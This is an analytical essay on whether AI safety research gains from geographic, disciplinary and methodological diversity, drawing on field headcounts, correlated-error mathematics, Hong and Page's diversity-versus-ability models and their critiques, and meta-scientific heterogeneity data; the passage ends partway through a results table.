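# Methodological and geographic diversity as sources of epistemic variety in AI safety research

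## Where AI safety researchers work, what they trained in and why it might matter

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (measuring what a system can do and how it behaves) and governance (the laws, standards and company policies that constrain developers). According to the forum post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, most of the field's talent works in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. Some people in the field worry that colleagues who live near one another, read the same things and answer to the same funders will make the same mistakes. Proposed remedies include building research centres elsewhere and recruiting people with different training, such as economists, security engineers or philosophers.

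Both remedies are meant to increase epistemic variety, which means differences among researchers in the questions they ask, the evidence they seek and the errors they make. A group without it has blind spots, which are hazards, assumptions or options that nobody in the group is likely to notice. It is also prone to correlated error, in which several researchers make mistakes that share a cause. Ten people who agree for one shared reason provide less evidence than ten who reached the same answer separately. The effective number of independent judgements measures this loss. It is the number of fully independent experts who would together be as accurate, on average, as the group.

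### Discipline, method, incentives and place

Researchers can differ in discipline, method, institutional incentives and location. For a cryptographer who grew up in Lagos and now works for an AI company in San Francisco, the discipline, or field of training, is cryptography. Method is the procedure that produces and tests a claim, such as proof, experiment, adversarial testing or fieldwork. Discipline doesn't determine method, because the cryptographer may go on attacking systems to see where they break or may start running the same benchmarks as everyone else in the office. Institutional incentives are what an employer, funder or publication venue rewards and penalises, and here the company sets most of them. Location includes both the place of work, San Francisco, and the place of origin, Lagos.

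If the cryptographer disagrees with a colleague, that one case doesn't show which attribute is responsible. With enough researchers, a statistician can divide up the variation in their judgements, and the part that comes from one attribute is called its variance component. This requires data that record each attribute separately, which questionnaires often don't provide. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of experts in AI safety and ethics, offers respondents four research areas: technical, normative, sociotechnical and governance. The technical option includes "proofs", a method, while the governance option includes economics, a discipline, so an economist who proves theorems about alignment could tick either.

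Where researchers come from matters to the argument about hubs because migrants may already supply some of the variety that a distant office would bring. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed about 330 researchers, most of them in academia and few of them specialists in safety. The majority worked in north-western Europe or North America, but more respondents came from other regions than worked in them. For AI talent in general, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, also distinguishes producing top researchers from attracting them. Assimilation, in which newcomers adopt a field's existing questions and assumptions, could weaken a migrant's different outlook after the move, and it could do the same to the influence of an economist's training.

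### What the headcounts show

The most detailed public headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post whose compiler listed every organisation they could find and estimated the staff of each. It puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, against 300 and 100 in the compiler's 2022 estimate. The later list also takes in organisations that the earlier one left out, so the growth is partly better coverage. Sorting the 604 active technical posts by employer gives this picture:

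| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40) |
| University groups | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| Non-profits, start-ups and independent projects | 332 | 55% | METR, an evaluator (31) |

Only two organisations on the technical list, with ten people in total, are labelled "interdisciplinary". Five more, with 21 people in total, are labelled as working on AI security. These labels describe an organisation's research but give little information about what its staff studied at university.

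The numbers are rough estimates. The compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, where the table has 30. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. The count mostly leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. The table also overcounts in places. It lists ten staff for the China AI Safety and Development Association, whereas *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes it as a network with no staff.

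Those notes come from a newer attempt, in which a contractor mapped the field's organisations, headcounts and budgets in spring 2026 for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. MATS was expected to publish the results later that year. The contractor repeatedly found people who would be counted several times, including one with senior positions at four organisations, while people working as contractors tended not to be counted at all. Organisations that work on several causes were also hard to count. One youth research programme, for example, devotes perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort to AI.

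Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety researchers by city. The 2025 table does not include locations, and the post on hubs lists cities without numbers. The nearest substitute is a count of articles by country in *AI safety*, a data page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. Authors at American organisations contributed to 21% of the safety articles released between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12% for China, 5% for Germany, and 4% each for Britain and India. Indian output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, while American output grew by two thirds. Indian articles received far fewer citations, perhaps partly because so many of them are recent.

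The Observatory includes much more research than the forum post. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition of safety, sometimes wrongly, and covers only those with English titles and abstracts. Some articles have no record of their authors' countries. The same write-up attributed 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, to American authors. The later page lists 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, a period that adds 2024 and leaves out only 2018, when few articles appeared. Actual output is unlikely to have fallen that way, so the classifier or the affiliation data probably changed between releases.

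The two counts seem to describe different fields. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third among the Observatory's organisations, but neither appears by name on the forum list, whose only technical group at a Chinese university has ten people. A field of about a thousand specialists, many of whom know one another, may well be concentrated in five cities, but the roughly 56,000 articles in the Observatory's data come from a wider range of places. How much new hubs could add therefore depends partly on whether those specialists read this wider research.

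Training is the least documented attribute. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, came overwhelmingly from machine learning and computer science. About half held academic positions, and more than a quarter did research in industry. But the survey was technical, so there was little reason to include lawyers or economists. An older source, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, gives the highest degree of the programme's former participants (40% a bachelor's, 40% a master's, 20% a doctorate) but not the subject.

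Job advertisements are evidence of the skills employers want, but they reveal little about who already works in the field. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* sorts three years of openings, up to March 2026, by the skills employers asked for. The openings come from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The charity cautions in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it lists only roles that fit its own view of the largest risks, and that it has surely misjudged some of them.

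### The case for new places

Arguments for spreading the field out come in two versions, which would direct funding to different cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* makes the local version. It proposes regional hubs, which are organised local centres for safety work outside the established ones, in the form of co-working spaces for new organisations, remote staff, independent researchers and student groups. It argues that too much co-location breeds groupthink and leaves novel ideas unexplored. Its evidence is that the British and Bay Area communities already have distinct priorities, and that the debate between them improves the work on both sides.

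That observation is plausible, but the post measures neither the difference nor the improvement. Place is also only one possible cause of the difference. The largest British employer in the 2025 headcount is a government institute, while the Bay Area has Anthropic, OpenAI and a cluster of non-profits, so the difference could come from what employers reward.

Most of the post is about recruitment. Mid-career professionals with established lives often cannot move to California, and many safety jobs require or strongly favour moving to one of the existing centres. A local office would let them switch careers without moving. This makes the choice between the two remedies less clear, because a hub in Seattle might matter mainly for the experienced security engineers who would join it.

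The post also gives four arguments against its proposal. Founding a hub well takes a lot of time that the founders could spend on other valuable work. There is little reason to open an office in a city without a safety community, but the community struggles to grow without an office. Hubs also cost money, though according to the post money is not the field's main constraint. Finally, concentration may be so beneficial that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London does net harm. This last objection bears most directly on variety, because close contact can spread a shared mistake as quickly as a good idea.

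The post names Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as candidate cities. None would satisfy the second version of the argument, which is about countries and cultures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI systems embed the values of the handful of countries where people design them, and cites researchers who expect the AI community to neglect many problems in India and other non-Western places. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded an accelerator for people who make videos about AI safety, made the complaint more personally in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*: "how do you know how I feel?" Singh's objection is as much about whose interests are heard as about whether researchers are right. It is also about where people come from, so an employer in San Francisco could partly address it by hiring people from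 other countries, without opening an office elsewhere.

### The case for different reading and different methods

A competing explanation, from within effective altruism, is that people in the field start from the same few texts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by quantitative reasoning how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the field's early money and staff. On this account, insiders expect newcomers to have read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. This is understandable, since nobody wants to keep answering the same beginner's objections. But it means that newcomers first picture the future of AI through the same few scenarios, which may influence even people who later reject them. The more similar people's intellectual backgrounds are, the more likely their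 mistakes are to be correlated. For example, Ben Garfinkel found that the classic arguments did not distinguish a sudden jump to human-level AI from a sudden jump beyond it, an ambiguity that had survived because too few people questioned the shared premises.

Mature sciences such as biology also expect newcomers to learn a canon. Proponents answer that biologists can check theirs against facts, whereas a persuasive essay about how AI might develop could become part of the safety field's canon without being tested. This answer was stronger when the field consisted mostly of essays. In the 2025 headcount, the largest technical categories are interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the safety of language models, and a miscellaneous group that is mostly empirical.

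Several people in the field replied that it is less uniform than alleged. One researcher had started working on safety before reading *Superintelligence*, despite disliking the Berkeley institute's approach, and brought intuitions from numerical computing that others lacked. Prominent figures such as Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano accept only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, so people don't have to agree with the canon to enter the field. The reply is fair, but researchers who disagree with a set of scenarios may still have started from them. The researcher from numerical computing also recalled talking to insiders almost from the first day, with no long stretch of independent thought.

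*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a broader criticism from AI ethics researchers, whose work centres on present-day harms such as discrimination. They say alignment researchers come from a narrow range of educational backgrounds and elite universities, and are mostly white men from affluent, secular homes. The criticism does not cover the cities where alignment researchers work.

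Nobody appears to have published a full argument that method matters more than location, but the parts of one exist and fit together fairly well. The argument would start from the fact that a benchmark misses whatever its questions leave out, whether it is run in Nairobi or Berkeley. Two colleagues in the same office, however, miss different things if one proves theorems about a system and the other tries to break it. On this reasoning, a new office that teaches the standard reading and runs the standard experiments would add staff but very little variety.

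Evidence of divisions within the field gives the argument some support. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that safety and ethics researchers form separate clusters, even though they publish at the same conferences and their themes overlap a good deal. Homophily, a measure of how much people keep to their own side, was 83.1%. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined which harms, methods and kinds of evidence each side accepts, and found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. A paper about a general failure might still protect those communities, but researchers who never name them are poorly placed to notice a harm that falls mainly on them.

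A 2026 article in Transformer describes a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 prominent safety experts what the AI safety community was getting wrong. Their main answers were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular".

One such remedy would change research procedures without requiring researchers to move. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) starts from a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who described a close-knit community with its own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The paper proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their claims and disclose the results of adversarial testing. Outsiders could then challenge the work from any city, even if the community remained close-knit.

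The argument has two weak points. First, both studies of published papers sort them by subject and don't compare subject with place, so they cannot show that place matters less. Second, social similarity can cause problems even when a group's members think in different ways. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) reviews research in which such socially homogeneous groups overestimate how much their members already agree on, fail to share critical information and face stronger pressure to conform. For example, a security engineer who depends on the same few people in Berkeley for friends, housing and the next grant may spot a flaw in a colleague's experiment and decide not to mention it.

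## How variety in a research field catches errors

Variety can also help a field even when nobody points out a colleague's mistake. When people average their estimates, errors that differ partly cancel. A group that knows more techniques can also make progress where any single technique would get stuck. Averaging estimates, noticing mistakes and searching for solutions benefit from different kinds of newcomer, so anyone who argues for recruiting economists or opening an office in Nairobi should specify which of the three they are relying on.

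### Averaging many judgements

Suppose that a government asks n experts for the probability that a safeguard on an AI system will fail, and takes the average of their answers. Assume for now that the experts are right on average, that each one's error has the same variance σ² (the average of its square), and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

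variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 30.7, so they are worth about 3.3 independent experts. Ten experts with the same correlation are worth 2.7, and even a million could not exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6, more than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

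The ceiling exists because each expert's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is private to that expert. Adding experts shrinks only the private part of the average error. In this simple case, ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. If all hundred experts rely on one benchmark that makes the safeguard look too strong, the hundredth expert does almost nothing to correct that error.

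In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) trace the correlation between judges to five factors. Two describe the environment: how many cues, or pieces of evidence, the judges have, and how strongly those cues correlate with one another. The other three describe the judges: how much they differentiate between cues, how they weight each one, and how reliable they are. The correlation among cues was central. If an economist and a cryptographer both judge a model by benchmark scores that rise and fall together, they will tend to agree even if they weight the scores differently. This is a reason to favour newcomers who bring their own evidence.

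Adding people can still help. Broomell and Budescu also found that adding judges typically helps faster than adding cues. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found a similar result when experts estimated correlations. Averaging estimates from several people generally improved accuracy much more than averaging several estimates from one person. "Methods" there means ways of asking a single expert for an estimate, so the result has little bearing on whether a field needs both proofs and experiments.

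Contact among experts can make their errors more alike. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites work by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see one another's predictions gave more similar ones, and the group's performance could suffer. A researcher who hears a colleague's forecast over lunch in Berkeley is in much the same position, and so is one who reads it online in Singapore. Distance therefore protects independence only if people form their own estimates before comparing them.

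Averaging also cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If every expert puts the risk ten percentage points too low, so does the average. More disagreement does not always help either. Suppose the true risk is 30% and two experts answer 20% and 50%. Their average is 35%, which is five points too high. If the second expert had answered 80%, the two would disagree more, but their average would be 50%, four times as far from the truth. According to the Diversity Prediction Theorem, the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the related criticism that ability and diversity play unequal roles in this equation.

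### Splitting the shared error by attribute

The effective-number formula treats every pair of experts alike. In a real field, two economists probably share more errors than an economist and a cryptographer do, and two people in one office may share more than two people on different continents. A simple additive model can separate these effects by treating each researcher's error as the sum of a part shared by everyone in the same discipline, a part shared by everyone in the same location, and a private part. The discipline parts are independent draws from a distribution whose variance is the discipline component, and the location parts are draws from a distribution whose variance is the location component.

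In the field's average judgement, each group's part has a weight equal to the group's share of researchers. Because the parts are independent, their variances add up after the weights have been squared:

variance from an attribute = its variance component × the sum of squared group shares

The sum of squared shares is also the probability that two researchers picked at random, where the same person can be picked twice, belong to the same group. It is 1 when everyone belongs to one group and falls as researchers spread out across groups.

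Suppose that the discipline component is 4 and the location component is 1, and that on both attributes 80% of researchers are in one group and 20% in another. The sum of the squared shares is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. If ten percentage points of the majority move to a new group, the shares become 70, 20 and 10%, and the sum falls by 0.14 to 0.54. This removes 4 × 0.14, or 0.56, from the variance of the field's average if the new group is a discipline, and 0.14 if it is a location. If the two components were swapped, a new location would remove 0.56 and a new discipline 0.14.

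The same steps apply to other starting points. Each row of this table moves ten percentage points out of one of the largest groups:

| Shares before (%) | Shares after (%) | Sum of squares | Variance removed if the component is 4 | Variance removed if the component is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 20 | 70, 20, 10 | 0.68 to 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 80, 20 | 70, 30 | 0.68 to 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 95, 5 | 85, 5, 10 | 0.905 to 0.735 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
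| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 20, 30, 20, 20, 10 | 0.26 to 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Moving a share d from a group of share p into a new group lowers the sum of squared shares by 2d(p − d), so a move of a given size lowers it most where the field is most concentrated. Even with components of 4 for discipline and 1 for location, a new location can remove more variance than a new discipline. If 95% of researchers work in one place and the largest discipline has only 30% of them, moving 10% of researchers to a new location removes 0.17, while moving them to a new discipline removes 0.16. AI safety is probably different, since its technical specialists seem to be more concentrated by training than by city. The table's second row also applies to hubs, because expanding a small existing centre removes less variance than founding one whose errors are new.

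These amounts are easier to interpret when converted into an equivalent number of independent judgements. If the private component is 5, one researcher's error has a total variance of 10. With both attributes split 80/20, the average of 100 researchers has a variance of 3.45, equivalent to 2.9 independent judgements. In this example, reassigning a tenth of the field to the new discipline raises that number to 3.5, a gain of roughly half a judgement. The new location raises it to 3.0.

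Assimilation reduces the gain. Suppose newcomers keep a fraction of their own group's error and adopt the majority's for the rest. In the 80/20 example, if they keep half of their own error, they lower the sum of squares by 0.075 instead of 0.14, so a new discipline removes 0.30 from the variance. If they keep only a fifth, it removes about 0.12, less than the 0.14 removed by a new location whose researchers keep their whole difference. Economists who join a Berkeley team and soon think like everyone else there could therefore contribute less than a distant office, even though the discipline component is four times the location component. The distant office also contributes less if its own recruits have assimilated.

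The components of 4 and 1 are invented, and the model's assumptions may fail. It assumes that every researcher has equal weight, that newcomers are as accurate as the people they replace, and that a new group's errors are unrelated to those of existing groups. But security engineers, for example, often studied computer science, so they probably share some of the field's existing errors. Discipline and location may also interact. For example, an economist in Delhi might see something that neither an economist in London nor a programmer in Delhi would. A hub that recruits lawyers changes both discipline and location at once, so researchers who recorded only the city would attribute the lawyers' effect to the place.

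Method and employer could each have their own error component, calculated with the same formula. Separating these components matters when comparing the two remedies, because a new office in a new country may still depend on the old funder, and any error caused by the funder's preferences would then remain undiminished. Surveys that compare groups of AI experts can help estimate the components, since people who answer the same question differ only because their errors differ. But no survey of disagreement can detect an error that all the respondents share.

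### Noticing a hazard

Researchers can average their estimates only on questions they already know to ask. If nobody has thought of a hazard, there are no estimates to average, and the field mainly needs one person to notice it. Suppose each member of a group has a 20% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. In a group of five, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one person notices it 67% of the time. In a group of ten, this rises to 89%, but a larger group doesn't help if none of its members has any chance of noticing the hazard.

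For example, a safeguard might block requests for dangerous information in English but let them through in Hausa. A team whose members speak only European languages might never test for this, while a Hausa speaker might come across it within a day. The speaker would have this advantage because of their origin, even if they lived in San Francisco. A security engineer, wherever they grew up, might be the first to ask whether an AI agent can read the password file on the computer that runs its evaluation. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person's social position shapes which questions seem worth asking.

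The contrast between the two groups depends heavily on the assumption that insiders have zero chance of noticing the hazard. If each insider has even a 1% chance, independently of the rest, a hundred insiders find it 63% of the time, almost as often as the five newcomers, and a thousand would almost certainly find it. The case for new people is strongest when insiders' chances are not independent because they miss a hazard for a shared reason, such as a common assumption or a standard test that leaves it out. Five new engineers who took the same course and check the same things may likewise have little more chance together than the 20% that one of them has alone.

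Newcomers who notice a hazard must also get the field to respond. If the field responds to each newcomer's warning with a probability of 25%, independently, each newcomer has only a 5% chance of both noticing the hazard and getting a response. The chance that at least one of the five does so falls from 67% to 23%. If a shared reason, such as doubts about the group's credentials, leads colleagues to ignore either all five or none, the chance is 17%. A hub that finds hazards but has no standing with the companies that build the models could fail at this step. A lone philosopher on a team of programmers could also fail if they don't know how to put the concern in terms that the programmers can test.

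### Searching for better solutions

Much research consists of trying to improve on the best existing solution, such as a method for detecting deception in a model. The best-known formal argument that variety helps with this is Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a hard problem and must choose between the 20 highest scorers and 20 people picked at random. They identify conditions under which the random group does better, and summarise this result as "diversity trumps ability".

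In the simulation, the possible solutions are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which allows 1,320 different searchers. A searcher with steps 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same four points ahead of wherever it is, then eleven, and then starts again with one. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. A searcher's ability is the average value at which it stops across all 2,000 starting points.

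In Hong and Page's model, each searcher in a group starts where the last one stopped, and the group finishes only when every member is stuck at the same point. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best searchers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random searchers reached 94.53. The best searchers tended to use the same steps and so got stuck in the same places. On average, two members of the best group differed in 71% of the positions on their lists of steps, compared with 91% for the random group. Individual ability varied little; in one representative run, the best searcher scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. When Hong and Page doubled the groups to 20, the random group's lead fell from about two points to one because the best group became more varied.

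They also proved a theorem to explain the result. It has four conditions:

- A searcher never moves to a worse solution, and gains nothing by searching again from the point where it stopped.
- No searcher finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every point except the best solution, at least one searcher can find an improvement.
- One searcher has a higher average score than any other.

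The theorem concerns searchers drawn at random from this population, with repeats allowed. It states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that N₁ randomly drawn searchers outperform the best N₁ from a separate random draw of N. This is because a large enough random group will contain every kind of searcher it needs, so someone can always make progress until the group reaches the best solution. A large enough pool, however, will contain so many copies of the best searcher that the top N₁ are all copies of it, and together they get stuck wherever one of them would alone.

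Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The first searcher moves from a to b and from c to d, the second moves only from b to c, and the third only from a to b. Averaged over the four starting points, the first scores 0.75 and the other two 0.6875 each. Starting from a, the first searcher gets stuck at b, the second moves from there to c, and the first then moves to d. The three together reach d from any starting point, whereas any number of copies of the first searcher would still get stuck at b if they started from a or b.

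In this example, two weaker searchers with different steps can beat the strongest one. The second and third searchers together get from a or b to c, which gives them an average of 0.8125 against the first searcher's 0.75, though they never reach d unless they start there. Romaniega also mistakenly says that no group could outperform the first searcher here without including it.

### Thompson's objection

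The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content. She first showed that it was false as published, because searchers can move back and forth between two solutions of equal value without improving anything, even when the published conditions hold. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs this. Her main complaint is that the repaired theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its conditions, which guarantee that everyone together always succeeds, that the best searcher alone sometimes fails, and that copies of that searcher do no better than one.

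Thompson illustrates the last point with a die. Each face stands for one of six problem-solvers, the first of whom is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. Among 10,000 throws, the best fifty will almost certainly all be copies of the first. The theorem compares these two groups, and unsurprisingly, six different problem-solvers beat fifty copies of one. Real employers cannot hire copies. Thompson says that ten copies of a house-painting program would paint the same wall ten times, but ten human painters would divide up the walls.

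This is a strong objection to citing the theorem as proof that organisations should hire for difference. Romaniega adds that the theorem can fail when two different searchers tie for first place, because a top group may then include both and find every solution that the whole population could find. It is therefore crucial whether two top researchers are more like copies or complements, which Hong and Page settle in advance by assuming a single best searcher and a very large pool.

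Thompson's criticism of the simulation is less successful. Thompson reran it with groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure and found that they did worse than the median random group, which suggested that randomness, rather than diversity, was responsible for the original result. But the measure compares lists of steps position by position, so it counts 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same numbers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, instead built groups whose members had as many different step lengths as possible between them. These groups significantly outperformed random ones, so the range of steps did help.

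That range may have given the random groups an unfair advantage. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that with Hong and Page's settings, the members of nearly half the random groups had all twelve possible steps among them, and only 13% of the groups lacked more than two. A group of ten researchers will rarely have almost every useful technique in its field, so the simulation probably overstates how much choosing recruits at random would help.

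### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues replicated the original simulation with groups of nine and found that the random group beat the group of top searchers in 97.6% of 1,000 trials. They then asked whether the top searchers were really experts. An expert who judges cars' fuel efficiency well this year should also do well next year. In the original simulation, every point has an unrelated random value, so the steps that work on one circle are nearly useless on the next, and the top searchers were mostly lucky.

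Grim and colleagues made the problems smoother so that expertise could help. They assigned random values only to points some distance apart and joined them with straight lines, so nearby solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. When it rose above 4, groups of the best searchers outperformed random groups. Their lead was small but consistent. With a factor of 6, they scored 0.760 and random groups scored 0.756, on a scale of 0 to 1.

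The paper's earlier version, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reports the correlation between searchers' scores on one problem and their scores on another equally smooth one. It was 0.16 for the original random problems, 0.89 at a smoothing factor of 1 and 0.98 at a factor of 4. Grim and colleagues conclude that diverse groups do better roughly where the best performers don't deserve to be called experts. Their figures only partly support this, because at factors of 1 to 3 success on one problem strongly predicted success on another, yet random groups still did better.

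Three other settings changed the winner:

- **More available techniques.** At a smoothing factor of 8, the best searchers won when steps could be up to 12 long, but random groups won when they could be up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups do better when the longest available step is at least three times the smoothing factor.
- **How the group works together.** In a tournament, all members search at once from the same point and then continue from the best solution that any of them found. This favours random groups much more than a relay does, although Hong and Page had reported that the choice made no apparent difference.
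- **Group size.** Small groups favour the best searchers. Larger ones favour random searchers, because the best ones go on duplicating each other's steps.

Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar pattern when they added a staircase of rising values to the random circle. Groups of the best searchers beat random groups when groups were small and climbing the staircase took only a few different steps. Random groups caught up at around ten members and had a slight advantage when both the group and the number of steps needed were large. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer, 2012) used a quite different simulation, in which groups made decisions from cues, and found that each change that made individuals less accurate also made their group more diverse. An employer who wants both accurate individuals and a diverse group may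 therefore often have to trade some accuracy for diversity, or the reverse.

A mixed team may be the best compromise. In the earlier version of the paper by Grim and colleagues, tournament groups with at least one expert and one random member beat all-expert and all-random groups at every level of smoothness, and groups of nine did best with three or four experts. In relays on smoother problems, the best mixture was about seven or eight experts and one or two random members, which still beat a group of experts alone. For an AI safety team, this suggests adding a few people with different techniques and keeping most of the specialists.

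Nobody knows how smooth the problems of AI safety are. Some skills clearly carry over, since a researcher who can find hidden behaviour in one language model has a good chance of finding it in the next. But researchers also worry about future systems that might behave unlike any before them, and past success would be a weaker guide to those. Grim and colleagues say that policymakers would need a programme of empirical research to connect such simulations to a real group's problems. Until someone does that for AI safety, the simulations can show how variety might help, but not how much.

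### Which differences the models contain

The searchers in these simulations differ only in their procedures. Hong and Page call this functional diversity, and in their general framework it has two parts: perspectives, or how people represent a problem, and heuristics, or how they look for solutions. Among real researchers' attributes, method matches it most closely. By this definition, two interpretability researchers in Berkeley and Bangalore who would run the same experiments in the same order would count as identical.

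That gives some support to the view that method matters more than place, but less than it may seem, because a model with no variable for location cannot show that location has no effect. Hong and Page think it plausible that geography, race, gender, age, training and experience influence how people approach problems. They treat the strength of that influence as a separate question, which their mathematics doesn't address. According to *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, researchers who conflate different concepts of diversity can draw unjustified conclusions. An example would be citing the theorem to support opening an office in a new country without evidence that researchers there work differently.

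A researcher's background might also matter through its effect on colleagues. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, reports that people reconsider their own positions when they work with others who differ from them in age, gender or culture. This effect requires contact. Hiring researchers from other regions into an established team would provide that contact every day, while a separate office abroad would provide it mainly through visits and calls.

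Variety also has drawbacks that Hong and Page's model leaves out, since each searcher in it instantly understands the solution that the last one passed on. Hong and Page acknowledge that the model omits communication and learning. They suggest that people who represent a problem in different ways may struggle to understand each other's solutions, and that firms might therefore prefer staff who share a perspective but use different heuristics. By that reasoning, a security engineer who already thinks in terms of machine-learning systems would be easier to work with than a philosopher, though the philosopher might be the one to point out that everyone has framed the problem badly.

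Some simulations include a network of who talks to whom, which works somewhat like location. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) distinguishes diversity of ability from diversity of knowledge. Mixing agents with different abilities worked best over every length of time, but when agents differed in knowledge, clustering similar ones worked better in the long run because it kept the network as a whole diverse. If the same holds among researchers, security engineers with unusual skills should join existing teams, while people who know different things might do more good in a hub of their own. However, the clusters in the simulation are groups of close contacts, so a new office whose staff spend their days in the same online discussions as everyone in Berkeley would not form a separate cluster.

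## Method against place, measured in other sciences

The variance components in the last section, 4 for discipline and 1 for location, were only an illustration. Surveys of AI experts provide some real figures, but much larger studies of other sciences compare method or profession with population or nationality. They examine how much experimental results vary, how well mixed teams perform and how unusual published research is. None of them counts blind spots directly.

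### How much results depend on method

When several research groups test the same hypothesis, their results differ partly by chance, because each group studies a limited number of people. The results may also differ because the groups study different populations, run different experiments or analyse their data differently. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compared these three sources of variation across 86 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of several results on one question. Almost all the data came from psychology, and the rest from economics.

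Their measure is the heterogeneity factor, H:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ² is the variance from chance in sampling, and τ² is the variance of the effects that the studies would find with unlimited participants. If those effects are all the same, τ² is 0 and H is 1. An H of 2 means that anyone who wants to generalise beyond one population, design and analysis should double the study's standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. By convention, an H of 1.15 is small, 1.41 medium and 2 large.

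Doubling the standard error makes a single result much less trustworthy. Suppose that 30% of the hypotheses in a field are true, and that a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If H is 1, a hypothesis that passes the test is true 88.5% of the time. If H is 2, the chance that it is true in general falls to 49.2%.

To isolate each source of variation, Holzmeister and colleagues looked for projects in which only that source varied. For populations, they used replication projects in which many laboratories ran an identical experiment on their own participants. For designs, they used projects whose organisers randomly assigned people from a single pool to different experiments on the same question. For analysis, they used projects in which several analysts received the same data and hypothesis.

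| What varied | What stayed the same | Papers | Meta-analyses | Median H | Range of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of subjects | Design and analysis | 13 | 70 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 3.91 |
| Study design | Population and analysis | 2 | 11 | 3.36 | 1.92 to 10.44 |
| Analyst | Data and hypothesis | 3 | 5 | 4.08 | 1.72 to 12.69 |

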